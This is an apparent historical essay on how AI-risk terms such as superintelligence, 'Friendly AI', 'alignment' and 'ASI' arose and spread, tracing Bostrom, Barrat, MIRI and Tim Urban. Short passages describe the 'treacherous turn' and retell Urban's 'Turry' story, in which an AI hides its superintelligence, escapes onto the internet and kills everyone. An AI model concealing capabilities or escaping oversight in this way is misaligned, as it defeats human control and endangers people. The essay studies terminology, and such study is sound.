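In the third chapter, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A **speed superintelligence** can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes, quotes his example of a human brain copied into software and run on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Five hours at that speed equal nearly six years of nonstop thought. At a million times the speed, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

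In *Speed superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo paraphrases the idea as a system that does what "a typical human mind" can do. Adding "typical" would make the definition include a very fast mind of ordinary ability, which might not produce a good thesis at any speed.

A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". It is best at problems whose parts can be solved in parallel and checked separately. A hypothetical example is ten million copies of a capable engineer's mind designing a spacecraft, with one group working on each valve and another testing the result.

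Bostrom had excluded corporations from the concept in 2003, but by 2014 he placed them near its edge. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that a corporation comes closer to collective superintelligence than to the other forms, but that Bostrom kept the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present human group. The word "current" in his definition excludes existing organisations, because no system can vastly outstrip itself. If firms improve a little every year, a firm in 2100 might vastly outstrip everything that existed in 2014 without ever having been far ahead of its rivals, and the definition leaves unclear whether that firm would qualify.

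*Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes a **quality superintelligence** as "at least as fast" as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom explained the idea by comparing humans with other animals. A chimpanzee could not learn algebra even in a hundred years, and there may be subjects that people would similarly be unable to learn. He also compared people who have a certain mental ability with people who lack it.

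Two of the forms continue older ideas. Speed superintelligence is close to what Bostrom had called "weak" superintelligence in 1998, after Vernor Vinge's "weak superhumanity", and quality superintelligence is close to the "strong" kind. The new names are more informative. "Speed" describes the advantage, and it would be strange to call a mind weak if it did a thousand years' work in a day.

Bostrom argued that the forms would differ in "direct reach", the tasks each was suited to, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A speed superintelligence, for instance, might spend a few thousand subjective years working out how to build a better kind of mind.

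Grace doubted that the collective form belonged on the same list. She compared intelligence with baking. A better baker can make a cake faster, make more cakes or make better ones, and a system can similarly think faster or better. Combining many minds seemed to her a means to one of those ends. She suggested that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could, at least as well, because it would not need to divide the task or pass messages between the parts. Someone who thought ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching together might be only slightly faster than one.

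A commenter in the reading group questioned whether adding minds helps much. Using four lists of important advances, the commenter calculated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One reported publishing a simple experiment on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, and finding that every later experiment had to be much harder. A well-organised collective could be very powerful if poor organisation is the cause, but if the easy discoveries are gone, progress might slow even for a superintelligence, whatever form it takes.

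Grace also pointed out that there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of a mind by a given factor, which is a problem for Barrat's "one thousand times more intelligent". A mind can run a thousand times as fast, and a group can have a thousand times as many members, but it is unclear what it would mean for an insight to be a thousand times better. Barrat did separate speed from quality in his story, where the ASI also solves problems billions or trillions of times faster than a person, but he had no names for the difference until Bostrom's three forms supplied them.

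### The 1997 wording under the 2014 title

People often quote Bostrom's 1997 definition of superintelligence when discussing his later book. In her 2024 post, Nerlich introduces *Superintelligence*, gives its full title and date, and then writes that Bostrom "defines" the term as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. She uses the 1997 wording, including the three examples. She does not say that the definition comes from the book, but a reader has no reason to think otherwise.

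The mistake is easy to make because the 1997 paper is free online and its definition is concrete, but the 2014 book is more famous. A writer who finds the definition attributed to Bostrom will tend to cite the book. Erler and Müller, who quote the book directly, have the later wording.

The confusion hides Bostrom's change from "the best human brains" to "humans", so a reader could think he had kept one standard for seventeen years. It also credits the book with a sentence that had been in circulation since the 1990s. A writer's phrasing can indicate which text they used, directly or through others. "Best human brains" points to the 1997 paper or one of the papers that followed it, and "domains of interest" points to the 2014 book.

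### Comparing the influence of the two books

Barrat gave later writers a short name, ASI, and a simple sequence in which AGI leads to it, while Bostrom gave them a definition to quote and distinctions to apply. In Mountain Beltway's *Our Final Invention, by James Barrat*, a geology blogger who had read both books found Barrat's the better introduction because it is more journalistic and has more about people. The blogger described AGI and "its likely rapid successor, artificial superintelligence (ASI)", following Barrat on both the order and the speed.

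Bostrom's contributions are easier to trace because people attach his name to them. The forum entries on speed and quality superintelligence cite page numbers in his book. His readers also had more help in learning his terms. *Superintelligence reading group*, an announcement posted on LessWrong on behalf of MIRI, invited people to discuss about half a chapter a week, beginning in September 2014. The schedule set aside one week for the three forms alone. No similar group is known for Barrat's book.

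Both books had some success with the public. The New York Times ranked *Superintelligence* seventeenth among best-selling science books for August 2014, the month Elon Musk publicly agreed with its warning about AI. The Huffington Post named *Our Final Invention* a definitive technology book of 2013. Even exact sales figures, which the ranking doesn't give, would not show how many people learned a term from either book, since some buyers never open a book and others already know its vocabulary.

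Reviews are better evidence because they contain the reviewer's own words, but a reviewer who writes "ASI" may only be repeating Barrat's term. Peter's blog shows the opposite problem, since a count based on his 2014 review would miss his later use of the abbreviation in a title. Allison Berke's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* reviewed Barrat and Bostrom together with Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind*. Its abstract describes a human-level intelligence that "will quickly bootstrap itself into superintelligence". Berke used the word that all readers would understand, although Barrat's abbreviation was available to her.

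Praise for *Our Final Invention* is weak evidence that a writer borrowed its vocabulary. In an introduction to a podcast interview with Barrat on Boing Boing (2017), the novelist who wrote *After On* called the book "the gateway drug" to thinking about the risks. This is first-hand testimony that the book drew someone into the subject, but the introduction uses the phrases "rogue superintelligence" and "super AI risk". Muehlhauser, whose endorsement on Macmillan's page calls it the best book yet on the most important problem of the century, continued to say "machine superintelligence" in his interview with io9.

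Citations favour Bostrom because scholars cite sources for definitions, as Erler and Müller did, but hardly ever for abbreviations. Barrat could therefore have had a large influence on the use of "ASI" and left almost no trace in a citation index. Bostrom's citations are also imperfect evidence, because a writer may cite his book for its argument about risk and take the definition from somewhere else. The distinctive wording of his 2014 definition can still identify a borrowing when there is no citation. "ASI" offers no such clue, because anyone familiar with "AGI" could have come up with it. A writer who used it in 2015 may have learned it from Barrat, from one of his reviewers or from neither.

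## How terms pass between writers on AI risk

Writers on AI risk rarely cite a source for the words they use. But since the 1990s they have mostly shared the same mailing lists, forums, reference pages and institutes, many of which have dated archives. The archives show fairly clearly how "alignment" replaced "Friendly AI" after 2014, but they show much less about "ASI". Two of the community's reference pages defined superintelligence without mentioning the abbreviation, one of them as late as July 2022.

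### Routes from one writer to another

An FAQ could spread a definition beyond the mailing list where it began. In 1998 Bostrom drafted an answer on superintelligence for an FAQ on transhumanism. He was writing the *Transhumanist FAQ* at the time, and more than fifty people contributed to it. Posts on the Extropians list itself were harder to find. In 2012 a commenter on Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, noted that the site holding the list's archive blocked search engines, so Google returned none of the posts. The commenter made a copy that Google could index.

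The Singularity Institute (now MIRI) also wrote white papers for newcomers. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from about 2010, explains "intelligence explosion" and "Friendly AI" in a few pages. It adds that later authors called Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity", so a reader could understand either term.

Terms could circulate on forums before their authors published them. Muehlhauser posted his timeline on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog. The timeline contains two terms that he credits to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was still two years from publication. "Perverse instantiation" means achieving a goal in a destructive way that nobody foresaw. A "treacherous turn" is the moment when an AI that has been hiding its strength acts against people. One commenter had discussed the book at a workshop after a 2011 conference.

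Forums became more important as the field grew. According to *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, about half the researchers in a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues named the Alignment Forum as their primary platform for sharing research. Posts there appeared under the word "alignment" at the top of the page, even if their writers preferred another term.

People also took words with them when they changed jobs. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, co-founded DeepMind, whose researchers later published a scale of "levels of AGI". In a talk announcement from Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP), researchers who studied the AI safety community argue that its members' spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations ensures their "continued input into global discourse about AI". That is plausible, but a word's appearance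 at a company does not show who brought it. For example, Jan Leike's title at OpenAI was "alignment team lead" by the early 2020s, but he could have learned the word "alignment" from papers or from colleagues.

### Retrospective labelling

Muehlhauser's timeline summarises each old text in current vocabulary and then usually quotes it. He uses "machine superintelligence" in his summaries of five works from 1959 to 1982, including Good's 1959 paper. In the passage quoted from that paper, Good wrote only of "a machine" able to design a better one. In the passages quoted from 1970 and 1982, Good wrote "ultraintelligent machine", with or without a hyphen.

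Using a single label for all these texts makes the history of the idea easier to follow, as Muehlhauser intended, but obscures the history of the words. For example, one of the five works, a 1974 article by Julius Lukasiewicz, uses Good's term "ultraintelligent machine". Someone who read only the summaries would miss this evidence that the term had spread to another author.

In a companion post, Muehlhauser quoted Good's 1970 hope that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards", and inserted the modern phrase "[concerning machine superintelligence]" after those words. The brackets correctly mark the addition as his, but search engines generally ignore brackets, so a search for "machine superintelligence" can return a sentence with Good's name and the date 1970. If someone then copies the sentence without the brackets, Good appears to have used the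 phrase himself.

The companion post also contains an early use of "artificial superintelligence". Muehlhauser quotes Jack Schwartz, a critic of AI, who wrote in 1987 that early successes might lead swiftly to "the construction of artificial superintelligences". The words are not in brackets, so they are Schwartz's own if Muehlhauser copied them accurately. They are 26 years older than the io9 article of April 2013, until now the earliest dated use. Schwartz meant machines that could explore scientific and engineering alternatives far faster than people. He did not abbreviate the phrase in this passage, so Barrat's book remains the earliest known text with "ASI". The quotation was on LessWrong in 2012, the year before io9 and Barrat used the phrase, but neither is known to have taken it from there.

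Later writers have relabelled Bostrom's ideas in the same way. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarise his argument as a choice between benevolent and "catastrophic ASI", although he is not known to have used the abbreviation. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) credits his 2014 book with first framing "the alignment problem", which Bostrom called "the control problem".

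Revised web pages can mislead in a similar way. The online copy of the institute's white paper from about 2010 opens with the name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", which dates from 2013. Further down it still uses "SIAI", the initials of the old name, so someone evidently updated only part of the text. A historian who trusted the original date would place the new name about three years too early.

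### Why the Singularity Institute dropped its name

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made "Singularity" famous, but most of his readers understood the word as accelerating technological change. The institute meant an intelligence explosion, which does not require accelerating change.

*Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, a LessWrong post from 19 June 2012, describes problems caused by the word "Singularity". A potential supporter sent the institute's summary of its mission to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word, apparently read no further, and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves. A friend in Britain avoided the word when talking about AI risk because people there thought Kurzweil's version was "a bit mental". One commenter knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another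 pointed out that the name also attracted intelligent people who were comfortable with strange ideas.

The post proposed four new names, including "The Center for AI Safety" and "A.I. Impacts Research". Organisations called the Center for AI Safety and AI Impacts exist today, but there is no evidence that their founders got the names from this post.

The institute had not expected to change its name within a year, but did so after seven months. MIRI (2013) announced on 30 January that Singularity University had acquired the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, in December. As part of the deal, the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. The change is therefore weaker evidence of hostility to the word "singularity" than it seems, although the complaints of 2012 came first. The institute chose a very general name because researchers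 had told it in market research that they might feel awkward working somewhere that sounded narrow or "partisan".

On his personal website, Yudkowsky gives a blunter reason for dropping the term "Singularity". He writes that it has acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and tells readers to "forget the word". He still describes the same intelligence explosion and calls its result "superintelligence".

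### From Friendly AI to alignment

The term "Friendly AI" caused problems as soon as people used it with outsiders. In the 2012 discussion of names, a commenter warned that people might take it to mean "making androids to be friends with people". Members of the institute's mailing list had been suggesting alternatives since at least 2009, including "humane AI" and "safely scalable AI".

Muehlhauser made the case for a change in *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* in 2014. He thought the term sounded whimsical and might suggest that MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*. He found fault with the other candidates too:

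- "Safe AGI" might strike researchers as a promise of the impossible, and "high-assurance AGI" even more so.
- "AGI control" might sound like slavery to anyone who thought machines could be conscious.
- "Ethical AGI" made the work sound like philosophy, and "beneficial AGI" did not sound much like engineering.

He disliked "AGI safety" least. A commenter whom he calls Toby agreed that "Friendly AI" had become an "albatross around our necks". Toby discussed the risks of AGI with parts of the British government and could not use "Friendly AI" there without undermining the argument.

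The main defence of "Friendly AI" came in a long reply, apparently by Yudkowsky, who argued that people who like technology hear "safe" as a code word for unlimited spending on tiny risks, as in campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified food. He also objected that "safe AI" suggested adding a safety module to an otherwise finished machine, when the aim was to design the whole system differently. He thought "Friendly AI" had the advantage of not sounding like anything. Muehlhauser answered that nobody objects to the phrase "computer security", which means some security, not perfect security. He added that MIRI most needed brilliant researchers, and that a "whimsical home-brewed term" made them harder to attract.

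"Alignment", which means making an AI's goals or behaviour agree with what people want, was not on his list. According to a comment in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had "aligned AI" by 20 November. The commenter recalled that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had suggested the word to MIRI that year. Another commenter asked Russell in person, and he said he had not coined the name of the problem. Both accounts may be true, since Russell could have suggested the word without inventing it.

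Russell's phrase was "value alignment". MIRI dropped "value" because it did not want people to think that teaching an AI human values was the whole problem. In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a contributor called davidad lists most of the later steps in the table.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2002 | A conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter discusses "value alignment" |
| November 2014 | Russell writes of "the value alignment problem", and MIRI's draft has "aligned AI" |
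| 2016 | The researcher Paul Christiano uses "AI alignment" |
| April 2018 | The first issue of a newsletter on AI alignment appears |
| July 2018 | The Alignment Forum opens |
| April 2020 | Wikipedia's editors rename "motivation control" as "alignment" |
| October 2020 | Brian Christian publishes *The Alignment Problem* |

The 2002 paper had only 18 citations when davidad wrote, so it probably had little direct influence, though Russell may have read it. Davidad concluded that almost every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI. The dates fit his conclusion, but they show only the order in which people adopted the term. A researcher who began using it in 2018, for example, might have got it from Russell.

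*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the term "AI alignment" to about 2016, in texts on the risks from highly advanced AI. The paper finds three meanings in use now. An AI may count as aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it, if it does not worsen undesirable trends in society, or if it does not pursue harmful goals of its own and escape human control. Work on alignment in one sense can set back alignment in another. For example, making a chatbot more accurate helps it do its tasks reliably, but may also make a system with harmful goals more capable.

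The meaning of "alignment" has therefore drifted at least as far as that of "Singularity" had by 2012, yet people in the field still use the word. Losing a clear meaning was probably not enough to drive "Singularity" out of use. Its new meaning also embarrassed the people who had used it in the old sense, whereas research on chatbots does not make "alignment" sound disreputable.

### Which terms the reference pages define

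The *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has about seventy entries. It is undated but cites a work from 2015, so this version dates from 2015 or later. It defines AGI, superintelligence and Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, but not ASI. It has no entry for "Singularity", "Friendly AI" or "alignment".

The glossary's omission of ASI is weaker evidence than it seems. Thirty-one entries cite Bostrom's 2014 book, usually with a page number, and the definition of superintelligence comes from it word for word. A compiler who works mainly from one book will tend to miss terms that the book does not use. The glossary also includes "seed AI" without mentioning Yudkowsky, who had claimed the term in 2001, so a term can spread without credit to its originator.

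The EA Forum (2020) belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its page on superintelligence was little more than a sentence when it was created on 23 December 2020, and an editor added most of the text in March 2021. The page defines a superintelligence as a cognitive system that vastly exceeds "any human" across all relevant domains, and notes that it could be a machine or a biological entity. The editors wrote "machine superintelligence" when they needed to specify machines. As of July 2022, almost nine years after Barrat's book, they had not added the term ASI.

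A community FAQ, *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, says that MIRI used "Friendly AI" in its early work but that the term "is no longer used". This is slightly overstated, since the EA Forum's page still directed readers to a Wikipedia article called "Friendly artificial intelligence" in 2021.

Research papers now use the abbreviation freely. Jha and colleagues spell out "ASIs", while Roytburg and Miller use "ASI" without explaining it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses the full phrase in its title. This small sample suggests that "ASI" became ordinary vocabulary in the field some time after the reference pages were written.

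### Studies of the community's language

No known study has measured how a term such as ASI passed from one writer to another. The closest studies count papers, words or co-authors.

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase in research from 2015 onwards. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2022) collected writing on alignment from several media and found rapid growth, with several subfields emerging in parallel. The growth began shortly after *Superintelligence* came out and MIRI adopted "alignment", so "superintelligence" and "alignment" both had a growing number of potential users. Neither study shows whether the terms drew people to the field or spread because people were joining it.

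*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) comes closest to studying vocabulary. It ranks the words in the titles and abstracts of AI safety papers by a score that favours words frequent in some papers but not common to all. The prominent words it discusses include "robust", "control", "agent", "adversarial" and "attack", but not "superintelligence". Much published work on safety evidently concerns the reliability of existing systems, and researchers could do that work without ever needing the word.

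Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics. From 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on either subject. AI ethics here means research on present harms such as biased algorithms. They then classified authors by the keywords in their papers and looked at who had written with whom. Of these collaborations, 83.1 per cent were between authors in the same category. About 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields.

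If people learn vocabulary from their co-authors, words probably pass more easily within each field than between the two. But the study sorted people into fields by their vocabulary, and 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both. The study also left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the discussion of superintelligence takes place.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions hold the AI safety community together. This helps to explain why its members share so many terms, though the paper does not count them.

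### Why some terms lasted

A term may survive because a famous book used it, because it has a convenient abbreviation, or because an institution backs it. The table compares these explanations for six terms. "Lasted" refers only to use by AI-risk writers, since the general public may still prefer a term those writers have abandoned.

| Term | Prominent book | Abbreviation | Institution | Result |
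|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Kurzweil, 2005 | None | Singularity Institute, to 2013 | Lost ground |
| Friendly AI | None | FAI | Singularity Institute, then MIRI to 2014 | Lost ground |
| Control problem | Bostrom, 2014; Russell, 2019 | None | None known | Lost ground |
| Alignment | Christian, 2020 | None | MIRI, later OpenAI | Lasted |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom, 2014 | SI | Singularity Institute, later MIRI | Lasted |
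| ASI | Barrat, 2013 | Is one | None known in its early years | Lasted |

A famous book does not always keep a term in use. Bostrom and then Russell supported "the control problem", but "alignment" still replaced it, and had already been spreading for six years before Christian's book. Kurzweil's success made "Singularity" less useful to the Singularity Institute. Bostrom's book helped spread "superintelligence", but AI-risk writers had by then been using the word for almost twenty years.

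Institutional support better explains the spread of "alignment", since a team at OpenAI and a forum both used the word in their names. Yet the Singularity Institute had promoted "Friendly AI" for more than a decade without persuading most outsiders. The two terms sounded different to people who had not already accepted the argument. A civil servant or a professor could say "alignment" without having to explain that they did not mean friendly robots.

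"Friendly AI" declined even though it had the abbreviation "FAI", and "alignment" spread without an abbreviation. Convenience matters more for ASI because the other two explanations are weak in its case. Barrat's book was less famous than Bostrom's, no institution is known to have promoted the abbreviation in its early years, and the people who compiled the reference pages ignored it. The best remaining explanation is its resemblance to AGI.

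## How ASI reached the general public

In January 2015 Tim Urban explained ANI, AGI and ASI as three successive levels of AI on his blog, Wait But Why. No earlier text is known to do this. Later writers repeated the three levels in business presentations, a report on a Swiss government site and an article in the record of a US House hearing.

### Urban's three levels

Urban's *The artificial intelligence revolution* (2015) came out in two parts, on 22 and 27 January. In the first part, which Gizmodo Australia republished in full, he sorted AI into three "calibers":

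- ANI specialises in one area. A program that beats the world chess champion cannot work out a better way to store data. Urban's other examples include spam filters, map apps and the computers that control anti-lock brakes.
- AGI is as smart as a human "across the board" and can perform any intellectual task that a human can.
- ASI comes with Bostrom's 1997 definition of superintelligence. Urban then adds that it ranges from a computer "just a little smarter than a human" to one trillions of times smarter.

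Urban's ASI entry contains two standards. His range includes a computer slightly smarter than a person, but the definition he had just quoted requires an intellect "much smarter" than the best human brains. The lower standard matches Barrat's. In the second part, Urban moved closer to Bostrom and described ASI as "way smarter than any human".

Urban described a progression from ANI through AGI to ASI. To get from ANI to AGI, he wrote, engineers need enough computing power and a way to make the machine intelligent. He used Ray Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a speed the fastest supercomputer had already passed. To make the machine intelligent, engineers might copy the brain, imitate evolution or build a computer that does AI research and rewrites itself.

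On the second stretch, the machine improves itself from the level of a "village idiot", a label Urban took from Bostrom, to Einstein's level, and then makes larger improvements more quickly. In his most extreme example, an AI that understands the world as well as a four-year-old produces a grand theory of physics within an hour. Ninety minutes later it is an ASI, "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". Like Barrat's thousandfold lead, this figure isn't based on any scale for measuring intelligence.

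Urban expected AI to stay at the middle level, where it matches human intelligence, only "for a brief instant", because a machine as intelligent as a person would also have a computer's speed, memory and reliability.

He also counted a copied human brain as artificial. In one example, engineers scan the brain of a man named Jim just before he dies and run it on a computer. Jim becomes an AGI, and the engineers can then try to turn him into an ASI. *Singularity Hypotheses* had grouped such copies with posthumans instead.

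### What Urban took from Barrat and Bostrom

At the end of the second part, Urban recommends three books. He calls Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the most rigorous, Barrat's *Our Final Invention* the best overview, and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* controversial and a lot of fun. He also lists about thirty other works, including Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* and Vinge's 1993 essay.

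Urban cites Barrat's book by page and takes two things from it: a comparison between warnings about AI and an official warning about vampires, and Barrat's survey at an AGI conference, in which 42 per cent of respondents expected AGI by 2030 and another 25 per cent by 2050. Urban credits nobody with the abbreviation "ASI", but he probably got it from Barrat, who had used it for the stage after AGI. That sequence had already reached online discussion of the book by December 2013, when a commenter on the forum MetaFilter dismissed the idea of going from "AGI to ASI in a matter of hours".

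Bostrom supplied more of the ideas. Urban distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence but omits collective superintelligence. He also uses Bostrom's names for the stages of an AI takeover. In his story, a machine called Turry, built to write notes in convincing handwriting, becomes superintelligent and hides it during a "covert preparation phase". It then gets access to the internet, its "escape", and kills everyone in a "strike" so that nobody can interfere with its note-writing.

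Urban also put "ASI" into other people's statements. He refers to what Bostrom "calls an ASI's strike", though Bostrom is not known to have used the abbreviation. In a quotation from Kurzweil, he replaces the subject with "[ASI]". He writes that Stephen Hawking said the development of ASI "could spell the end of the human race", with "ASI" outside the quotation marks. A hurried reader could miss which words are Urban's and conclude that all three men used the term.

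Urban relabelled survey results in the same way. In 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked experts about "human-level machine intelligence", which Urban called AGI. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2040. The median estimates for superintelligence were a 10 per cent chance within two years of human-level machine intelligence and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. Urban guessed that the experts would have given an even chance within twenty years, and added twenty years to 2040 to get a date of 2060 for ASI.

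A straight line between the two answers gives about nineteen years, so Urban's guess is reasonable. But the sum of two medians is not necessarily the median of the total, so 2060 is his own estimate rather than a survey result.

### How far the article spread

The earliest figure comes from *The AI Revolution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the day the second part appeared. The poster, whom a commenter calls Ryan, wrote that the first part had 22,000 shares on social media and "probably hundreds of thousands of views". He gave no source for the share count, and the view count was evidently a guess. Even an exact share count would not show how many people read as far as the definition of ASI.

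Other websites recommended Urban's article. *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015), a blog post published on 4 February, quoted its passage about self-improvement. In June, *Wait But Why* (Guan, 2015), a notice on the Future of Life Institute's website, called the article "a perfect primer for the layperson". The institute campaigns on the risks of AI, and Elon Musk had recently given it $10 million. Knowledge at Wharton, reporting on a talk Urban gave at the business school, named Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as fans of Urban's blog.

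The article was still being quoted in February 2026, when Huffman (2026) wrote in *Quote of the Day*, on a personal blog, that its predictions read like "today's headlines".

Some readers of the article did not adopt its vocabulary. One commenter on the forum post described how the article had changed their mind, but wrote "SAI" throughout, a variant George Dvorsky had used once in his interview with Luke Muehlhauser. Kottke used "superintelligent AI" in his title.

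### Muehlhauser's corrections

In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (20 May 2015), Muehlhauser wrote that Urban's posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book. He agreed with them in general but corrected many details, including several about the three levels.

Urban had written that ANI "equals or exceeds" human ability at a specific thing. Muehlhauser replied that this was the goal, and that many narrow systems had not reached it. In May 2015, computers reliably beat people at chess but not at Go, so under Urban's wording a Go program was not an ANI, an AGI or an ASI.

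Muehlhauser also disputed Urban's claim that each advance in ANI adds a brick to the road towards AGI and ASI. He thought most such advances would probably contribute nothing to AGI, because many methods do well at first and then turn out to be dead ends.

Urban wrote that most models for reaching AGI involve self-improvement. Muehlhauser asked, "Says who?" He expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before AGI, and self-improvement to take over between AGI and superintelligence. Progress toward AGI would then be limited by the number and skill of the engineers, so its pace would be little help in predicting how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence.

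He had two objections to the ninety-minute scenario. A very fast transition from AGI to ASI was still a minority view among experts, as Urban's second part showed. And a machine cannot gain all its knowledge by thinking faster, because some of it comes from experiments. If a drug takes six weeks to work, for example, even an ASI must wait six weeks to see the result, unless it can predict it from what it already knows.

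Muehlhauser preferred to take dates from the most-cited living AI scientists rather than from the combined survey results. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2050, ten years later than the date Urban used. If Urban had started from 2050, his method would have put ASI at about 2070.

Muehlhauser seems to have adopted Urban's term for the length of the discussion. He had not used "ASI" in his interview with Dvorsky about a year earlier. In the reply he writes "AGI/ASI" and "If the ASI is an uploaded human", both in answer to passages where Urban had used the abbreviation, but he returns to "machine superintelligence" when he describes MIRI's work.

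### Whether the three levels form a ladder

A machine can be far better than people at one task and worse at another, which a ladder with one position for each system doesn't show. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* says that AI already far exceeds people at some tasks, such as rapid arithmetic and memory, but falls short at others. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* describes calculators as already "a form of narrow superintelligence", though they would belong on the lowest level of Urban's scale.

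Urban's levels do not have to come in order, because he combined a strict definition of AGI with a looser one of ASI. An AGI must be able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, while the definition of ASI he took from Bostrom requires superiority only in "practically every field". Suppose a system far outperforms the best humans at ninety-nine intellectual tasks out of a hundred but cannot do the last one at all. By these definitions, it may well be an ASI even though it is not an AGI.

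TechTalks' *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)* (2022) criticises the scheme more broadly, using Urban's article as its example. It calls the three categories a "false continuum" because they do not correspond to particular technologies or areas of research, and nobody starts by working on ANI and finishes with ASI. This objection is sound within its limits, since a better spam filter is not a step towards a general mind. A second argument, that comparing today's software with AGI is like comparing horses with unicorns, is weaker because it assumes that AGI will never exist, which is the point in dispute.

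A reader replied that they could not recall one paper, out of hundreds on AI, that used all three terms. The article's author answered that the criticism was aimed at business leaders, and complained of "too many corporate and government presentations" that open with the categories. At the time, the terms were apparently more common in such presentations than in research.

Other writers have tried to fix the scheme by adding a level. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that a stage is missing between narrow and general AI. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places "artificial broad intelligence", which includes large language models, between the two. That paper has no separate level for ASI, but it expects AGI to be "smarter than humans", so its top level partly overlaps with ASI.

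There is a strong case for a category between narrow and general AI. A chatbot that translates, writes software and explains tax law does more than one narrow task, but Urban's definitions put it in the same class as a spam filter until it can do everything that people can. People still use his scheme for teaching, probably because three levels with matching abbreviations are easy to remember.

### Where ANI came from

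"Narrow AI" is an older term than "ANI". VentureBeat's *What is artificial narrow intelligence (ANI)?* traces the term to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). That year Kurzweil defined narrow AI as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". Urban defined ANI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence or efficiency at a specific thing". He almost certainly adapted this from Kurzweil, since the wording is so similar and he recommends Kurzweil's book. The mistake that Muehlhauser corrected was therefore at least ten years old.

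Kurzweil probably did not coin "narrow AI" either. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used the phrase at about the same time in their book on AGI to describe programs that play chess or diagnose diseases.

"Artificial narrow intelligence" looks like a copy of "artificial general intelligence" with one word changed. Researchers called their chess programs AI until others wanted to contrast them with AGI, just as people needed the name "acoustic guitar" only after electric guitars appeared.

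Who made the change is unknown. Seth Baum's October 2013 review of Barrat's book presented ANI as a term that researchers already used, so Envisioning's online glossary entry, *ANI (Artificial Narrow Intelligence)*, is wrong to date the term to 2014. Neither the review nor Barrat's opening chapter contains all three abbreviations (ANI, AGI and ASI), so Urban's article remains the earliest known text that does.

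### How later writers repeated the levels

By May 2017 the series had become standard material for beginners. TechTalks' *What is narrow, general and super artificial intelligence* (2017) presented it as jargon that readers might already have heard. A critical article on the same site in 2022 states that Bostrom "claims we have achieved ASI" when machines surpass the best humans in every field. Its footnote there cites Bostrom's paper on superintelligence, which does not use the abbreviation. Urban had put Bostrom's definition under the heading "ASI" seven years earlier, which is probably one way Bostrom came to get credit for the term.

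The levels reached politics through the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The record of a US House hearing on 16 July 2025 includes an article from The Blaze (2025) about Beck's "three stages" of AI. Beck says things get "really, really creepy" at the third stage and that the road from AGI to ASI could be very short. Urban had also used the image of a road, but it is too common to prove that Beck had read him.

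Writers who repeat the series often change what the top level requires.

| Text | What ASI must do |
|---|---|
| Urban, first part, 2015 | Be anything from "a little smarter" to trillions of times smarter than a human |
| Urban, second part, 2015 | Be "way smarter than any human" |
| The Blaze, 2025 | Surpass human intelligence in all areas |
| CYD Campus' *What is Superintelligence?*, undated | Exceed human cognitive performance in all domains |
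| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) | Surpass people in virtually all domains, and potentially set its own goals |

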